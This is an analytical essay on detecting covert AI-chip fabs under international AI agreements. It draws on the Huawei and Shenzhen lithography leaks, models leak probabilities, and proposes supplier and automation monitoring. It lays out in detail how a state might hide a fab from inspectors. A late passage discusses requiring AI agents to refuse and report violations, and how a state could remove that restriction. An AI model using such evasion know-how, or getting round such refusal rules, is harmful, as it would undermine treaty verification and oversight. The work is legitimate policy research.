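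In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The report drew on interviews with several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images showed a complex that had been under construction since 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Two start-ups, the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure, ran two of the sites. SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei laboratory and had kept a low profile for several years, according to TrendForce.

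Huawei ran the third site. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, an online forum discussion, reposts passages of the newspaper's article in which people familiar with the site said it would make 7-nanometre phone chips and Huawei's Ascend AI processors. They also said that construction would finish within months, that production was at least a year away, and that Huawei wanted to use mostly Chinese equipment that was still being tested. Only someone close to the project could have known most of this, and satellite images could not have shown it.

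Outsiders therefore heard about Huawei's network within two years and about the chips at this site after roughly three, before the site had made any. That would be early enough for inspectors to act, but the evidence fell short of proof. In its later report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis described fabs dedicated to Huawei and staffed by its employees, but still said only that it believed Huawei owned and operated them.

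The formula predicts an early leak for a project this large. With several plants, their builders and billions of dollars' worth of foreign equipment, pNT would be large even if p were low. The model fab would have far fewer people and orders, so Huawei's experience is a poor guide to how soon it would leak. The buildings in Huawei's case also stood in plain view in a large city, and no inspectors were looking for them. An AI agreement would give the state more reason to hide a fab and outsiders more reason to look for one.

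### The Shenzhen lithography machine

The second project, the prototype lithography machine that former ASML engineers built in Shenzhen, involved fewer people and tighter secrecy. Two people who knew about it gave most of the account in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A third source backed the claim that Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across the country. Other sources described the recruitment of foreign experts and conditions inside Huawei.

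The sources knew many details about the laboratory's work. They said the machine filled almost a whole factory floor and produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The sources also knew where some of the parts came from, and that about 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to copy them.

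This came out despite strict precautions. Some recruits received identity cards in false names, and the project barred them from telling anyone outside that they were there. Huawei kept teams isolated from each other and restricted phones for the more sensitive work. One former ASML engineer still recognised old colleagues working under aliases. In a field with few experts, people who have worked together can learn who else is on a project even without knowing its full purpose.

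When Reuters published its report in December 2025, the government's effort had been running for six years and the prototype had been complete for less than a year. How this compares with the formula depends on who counts as knowing. If 3,000 engineers knew for all six years, and the chance of a leak had reached 50% by then, p would be about 0.00004, which is within Grimes's range. If only 300 knew, p would be about 0.0004, a little above the range. Most people joined after the start, which would make the true person-years lower and p higher.

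Both figures have the same bias as his, since a similar project that stayed secret could not be included for comparison. Several people also talked to the same news agency, so their leaks were probably not independent. A reporter who finds one source will look for more, which raises the leak rate for everyone on the project.

The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to Reuters, so the doubts that *American Affairs* raised about the report remain open. The six years also cover only the time until the first public report. An intelligence service may have had a source inside the project long before then, and would have had good reason not to reveal it.

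## Does automation weaken human detection, or move it elsewhere?

Huawei's fabs and the Shenzhen lithography machine became public partly because so many people worked on them. A highly automated fab would need far fewer. An intelligence service might lose a potential source with every job a machine takes over. But knowledge about the fab might also move to the remaining workers or to the companies that supply the machines, some of whom may be easier to reach. Both effects can happen at once, and their balance depends on how far automation goes.

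### A small crew is easier to vet

The case that automation weakens detection is stronger than the reduction in staff alone would make it, because a state that needs fewer people for a covert fab can be more selective about whom it chooses.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country have the right skills. Of these, 300 are loyal or cautious, and each has a 0.0001 chance of revealing the fab in any year. Each of the other 700 has a 0.001 chance. With perfect vetting, a crew of 180 would come entirely from the first group, while a crew of 650 would have to include 350 people from the second. The table applies the earlier leak formula over five years.

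| Crew | Chance of a leak, perfect vetting | Chance of a leak, vetting no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 650 people | 85% | 91% |
| 180 people | 9% | 48% |

Cutting the crew by 72% removes 72% of the expected leaks if vetting is useless, but about 95% if it is perfect.

No service vets perfectly. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, recalls that Harold Nicholson, who taught spying techniques at the CIA, sold the names of its trainees to Moscow. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, an American research institute, was giving his own views in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. But AI may improve vetting. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, predicts that rival services will use AI to analyse their own security-cleared staff and find the vulnerable ones before Western services do. Watching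 180 people in this way would be much easier than watching 650 and their families.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. A violator who needs a smaller crew has fewer accomplices and can more easily make sure they are loyal.

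Automation might also reduce the need for foreign experts, who are among the easiest people for an outside service to approach because they have colleagues abroad and usually go home eventually. TSMC in Arizona and Rapidus in Japan both relied on foreign expertise. If AI could guide local staff through the same work, a state could do without most of these experts. But so far there is little evidence that AI can start up an unfamiliar process without experienced engineers.

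### The people who stay know more

The opposing case is that automation first removes operators and technicians, who know least about the product. The model fab has 150 process, yield and integration engineers today, about one for every five of its 800 steps. The near-unmanned crew has 35, or one for every 23 steps, so each of them would understand much more of the process.

Automation and software staff, who can see the records for every product, hardly decline in number. The table adds the two groups together because people in either could describe the product in some detail. It gives the chance that at least one of them does so within five years at a leak rate of 0.001.

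| Crew | Engineers who know the process | Automation and software staff | Both groups | Chance of an informed leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 650 people | 150 | 35 | 185 | 60% |
| High automation, 450 | 115 | 45 | 160 | 55% |
| Near-unmanned, 180 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 30% |

High automation removes 200 jobs but only 25 well-informed people, so the chance of an informed leak hardly changes. An intelligence service would lose mostly vague reports, though it would also lose some confirmation that the fab exists. The claim that knowledge stays within the service's reach holds up well at this level of automation.

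It doesn't hold up for the near-unmanned fab. Each of the 70 informed people would be a better source than most of today's 185, but that doesn't help if none of them talks. If the state could also vet those 70 closely, their leak rate would probably be below 0.001.

Automation also moves some knowledge out of the fab, as remote diagnosis shows. Suppose four new suppliers provide the transport system, the unpacking machines, the mobile robots and the control software, and ten people at each deal with the fab. That adds 40 people who know something about it, compared with the 200 jobs that high automation removes. The 40 don't fully replace the 200 as potential sources, but if they live in another country, a foreign intelligence service might reach them far more easily than anyone inside the fab.

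### Who sells wafer transport

The argument about suppliers is strongest where one or two companies control a market, because inspectors can then ask them about every order. ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet scanners is the best example. Wafer transport is less concentrated. MarketsandMarkets' *Fab Automation Companies* names Daifuku as the market leader and calls Murata Machinery, also Japanese, a critical player. But MarketPublishers, which sells market research, lists 12 manufacturers in three tiers, including SFA Engineering, Mirle, Fabmatics, the Chinese company SMCore, and KUKA, a German robot maker with a Chinese owner. These rankings don't show how much of the market Daifuku and Murata hold, and a state with a domestic manufacturer might not need them. Inspectors would therefore need reports from makers in several countries, including any country they suspected.

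A transport supplier would know a good deal about its customer. Murata Machinery (brand name Muratec) designs, manufactures, installs and supports its systems, so its employees stay involved from design through repair. The designers need a plan of the clean room because a hoist has to stop above the loading shelf of each tool. If the model fab's 250 tools had two shelves each, the track would need 500 stops.

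The supplier would also know how many carriers the storage units hold, which gives a rough estimate of output. The number of lots in progress equals the lots started each month multiplied by the months each lot spends in the fab. If the fab stores 600 carriers and wafers take three months, the estimate is 200 lots started a month, or 5,000 wafers. This is an upper limit, because many carriers hold test wafers or nothing. At IBM's East Fishkill fab, it would have overstated production by eight to ten times.

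Muratec also promotes a plan it calls "Full Fab AUTOMATION", which extends automated transport to the loading and shipping areas outside the clean room. The software for such a system would record deliveries and shipments as well as movements between tools.

Inspectors might notice a secret fab's order for an overhead transport system. In the overhead-track simulation by Gu and colleagues, 100 vehicles shared at least 3,600 jobs an hour, or 36 each. At that rate, the model fab's 220 trips an hour would need about six vehicles, or 12 if every carrier stopped at a storage unit on the way. An average advanced-logic fab, with 32,000 wafer starts a month, would need 40 to 80. The model fab's order would be small, but an order for a complete system from an unfamiliar customer would still be unusual. MarketsandMarkets reports that Murata launched a transport system in February 2025 designed for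 fabs with extreme-ultraviolet scanners. An order for that version would also suggest what kind of chips the buyer planned to make.

The smallest fab considered earlier would not leave this trace, because staff could move the wafers by hand. Inspectors can therefore use automation suppliers to help find a fab of moderate size, but would have to rely on the makers of chipmaking tools to find a very small one.

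### What software and data links could reveal

Automated fabs depend on software that needs updates and repairs. A supplier that provides these over a network would have a record of each connection's address, time and software version. An intelligence service might obtain the same information by watching the network, without recruiting anyone.

The amount of data sent would not reveal the fab. The model fab's 250 tools could produce 62,500 sensor readings a second. If each reading takes four bytes, sending them all would need a connection of about 2 megabits a second, less than some video streams use. An intelligence service would therefore have to identify what the fab was connecting to, such as a toolmaker's support server. If the supplier cooperated, inspectors could compare its list of connected sites with the list of declared fabs.

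A covert fab could cut itself off from outside networks. Both SCSP and Mulligan name such "air-gapped" systems among the targets that still require a human source. Isolation also creates work for staff, who would have to bring in software updates and take out fault records whenever they needed a toolmaker's help. If each of the model fab's 50 types of tool needed four updates a year, staff would have to bring in about 200 a year, or about four a week.

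Automation lets an insider take much better evidence. The model fab's transport system would record about 160,000 trips a month. At 100 bytes per trip, a month's records would fill only 16 megabytes, yet they could show the fab's output, the length of its process and the tools used at each step. A software engineer could supply records that inspectors could check, whereas an operator in an older fab could only describe what he had seen, so a larger share of leaks might lead to action. A state would presumably restrict access to those records, but some people would still need them to run the fab.

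### Does AI make human sources more valuable?

Mulligan argues that human intelligence will become more important as AI improves. AI will make technical intelligence, such as satellite images, cheap enough for many countries, so it will no longer give any of them much advantage. He compares this to betting on horses. Gamblers who used statistics made fortunes in the 1980s, but every serious gambler now uses them, and the advantage increasingly comes from judgement that the data can't provide.

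He also expects AI to flood electronic channels with false information. If a state made ten fake phone calls for every real one worth hearing, intercepting calls could be useless or even misleading, but a person inside the organisation could identify the real ones.

Both arguments apply to a covert fab. Anyone may be able to buy a satellite picture of it, while only a few people can say what it makes. But Mulligan is describing the value of one more source, which rises as sources become scarcer. A service searching for a fab also cares about its chance of finding any source, and that chance falls as there are fewer of them. He acknowledges that the value of human intelligence as a whole declines as fewer people have access to the information. A near-unmanned fab is such a case, though he doesn't discuss fabs.

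Meeting a source is also becoming more dangerous. SCSP warns that phones, payment records and cameras are removing the anonymity that spies depend on, and calls the classic methods "untenably risky". According to Mulligan, security services have long collected more data than they could examine, but AI can now search it for patterns, including old recordings of an officer's movements. Small drones could also follow each suspected officer around the clock, and facial recognition could identify the people the officer passes. These warnings are informed opinion. SCSP drew on workshops that included former intelligence officers, but neither SCSP nor Mulligan gives figures for lost agents or cancelled meetings.

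According to Mulligan, a security service can't check every paper cup dropped in a city for a hidden message, but it can check every cup that a known intelligence officer drops. A small fab crew makes this checking more effective, because the service would have only 180 people to look for near foreign officers.

AI could help the intelligence officers too. SCSP suggests that one system could identify people who have doubts about their work and access to secrets, and then hold hundreds of preliminary conversations at once. A human officer would take over once someone seemed willing to talk. SCSP's example is a fictional researcher in 2028 who has been posting anonymously about research ethics. Such a system would help most with large, scattered groups, like the 500 toolmaker employees who might handle a covert fab's orders. It would help less with a crew of 180 whose phones and travel the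 state controls, because they would be hard to reach however much time officers had. AI-assisted recruitment is therefore another reason to expect detection to move towards suppliers.

Even a willing source needs a listener who understands the subject. Mulligan doubts that most CIA officers would recognise the importance of a passing mention of extreme-ultraviolet lithography and recommends basic AI training for all of them. He also thinks some potential sources will care more about the danger of AI than about US-China rivalry. In a covert fab, that motive would affect only people who knew what the chips were for.

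AI also makes it easier to fake a report of a secret fab. Until recently, few people could maintain a false story under questioning or produce convincing photographs, but AI can help with both. Suppose an agency receives one true report and 20 false ones, and can investigate only ten, chosen at random. It has a 48% chance of investigating the true one. If AI raises the number of false reports to 100, the chance falls to 10%.

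Better screening could recover much of the loss. Mulligan cites an AI model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. A system that was right only 80% of the time would cut the 100 false reports to 20 and bring the chance of investigating the true report back up to 38%.

### How much AI agreements rely on people

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These technical layers mostly check chips that inspectors already know about. They would not cover chips from a covert fab, so the layers that rely on people would matter more for detecting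 one.

Baker and colleagues warn that, in AI development, AI systems could replace many of the engineers who might otherwise report a violation, although managers, data centre builders and maintenance staff would probably remain. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The same concern applies to the model fab, whose workforce of 650 is of similar size.

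Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year, and they suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chipmaking. Their list of measures for fabs doesn't discuss how many workers a fab needs. They worry that other ways of making chips could become practical, especially with help from highly capable AI. If AI replaced experts in this work, tracking experts would reveal less.

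*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on AI research, and whistleblowers to help find existing chips. MIRI believes its plan would work if governments adopted it today, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Five include whistleblower protections, four include human intelligence or interviews, three include fab inspections, and only two would monitor where researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They are describing hidden data centres, but automation would have the same effect on a fab of any size.

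*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader objected that both governments could probably run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of covert projects a best guess on which the team's intuitions differed, and asks for new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. Fab automation would be a sensible addition to that research, because a plan lasting until 2040 would have to cope with the fabs of the mid-2030s.

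### What a verifier could change

The most direct response is to monitor the suppliers who now hold the knowledge. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of key facilities in the chip supply chain. It could include the makers of transport systems, fab robots and factory software, as well as toolmakers and mask shops. Each would report new customers and sites that asked for support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* already recommends monitoring the sales of fab suppliers, and this would extend the monitoring to automation suppliers.

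Supplier employees would also need a safe way to report something odd. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure, anonymous channels, though for reporting secret AI projects. Finance staff could be useful too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers could explain complex payments or hidden funding that investigators can't interpret from bank records.

At declared fabs, a smaller workforce could help inspectors. At four interviews a day, they would need about 160 working days to interview all 650 of the model fab's current staff, but 45 days for a near-unmanned crew. They could interview the 45 automation and software staff in the high-automation crew in 11 days. Baker and colleagues favour regular meetings in person, which make it harder for an employer to suppress whistleblowers. They also think a group would struggle to lie convincingly in interviews, but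 a small, well-prepared group might find it easier than a large one.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends funding research into lie-detection technology and using it on researchers and officials likely to know about covert projects. Baker and colleagues accept that better lie detection would strengthen interviews but decline to recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. That is a serious objection, since a state running a covert fab could use the same technology to find whistleblowers.

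Instruments could replace some of the witnesses that automation removes from declared fabs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* proposes sensors on chipmaking machines or their power supplies, and checks of a building's design to find secret rooms. Inspectors could also monitor the automated transport system. A hidden line starting 280 wafers a month would add about 9,000 trips to the roughly one million a month in an average advanced-logic fab, too few to stand out. But if inspectors installed their own readers along the track, they could compare each carrier's radio tag with the list of declared lots. The state would then have to falsify the lot records to hide the extra wafers, and tool logs would provide another check.

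Mask changes can also expose a hidden product, unless the product copies a declared design. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because the change requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that rules could require AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Similar rules could apply to AI agents that run fabs. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know that something was wrong. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably feasible, after a few years of research, to make current models refuse to violate agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult for more capable models. The state might also train its own system without the restriction, so the rule would work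 best where fabs buy their software from foreign suppliers.

Finally, verifiers could make violations easier for workers to recognise. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims to inspectors, which would help at declared sites. For covert sites, a public list of declared fabs would let a worker or supplier check whether a site was missing. The notes to If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty mention a more drastic fallback, a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring their production proves impossible. Anyone who learned that a fab was making AI processors would then know that it was breaking the agreement. But the ban would also prevent every legitimate use of new AI chips, and inspectors would still have to check that the remaining fabs made only other products.
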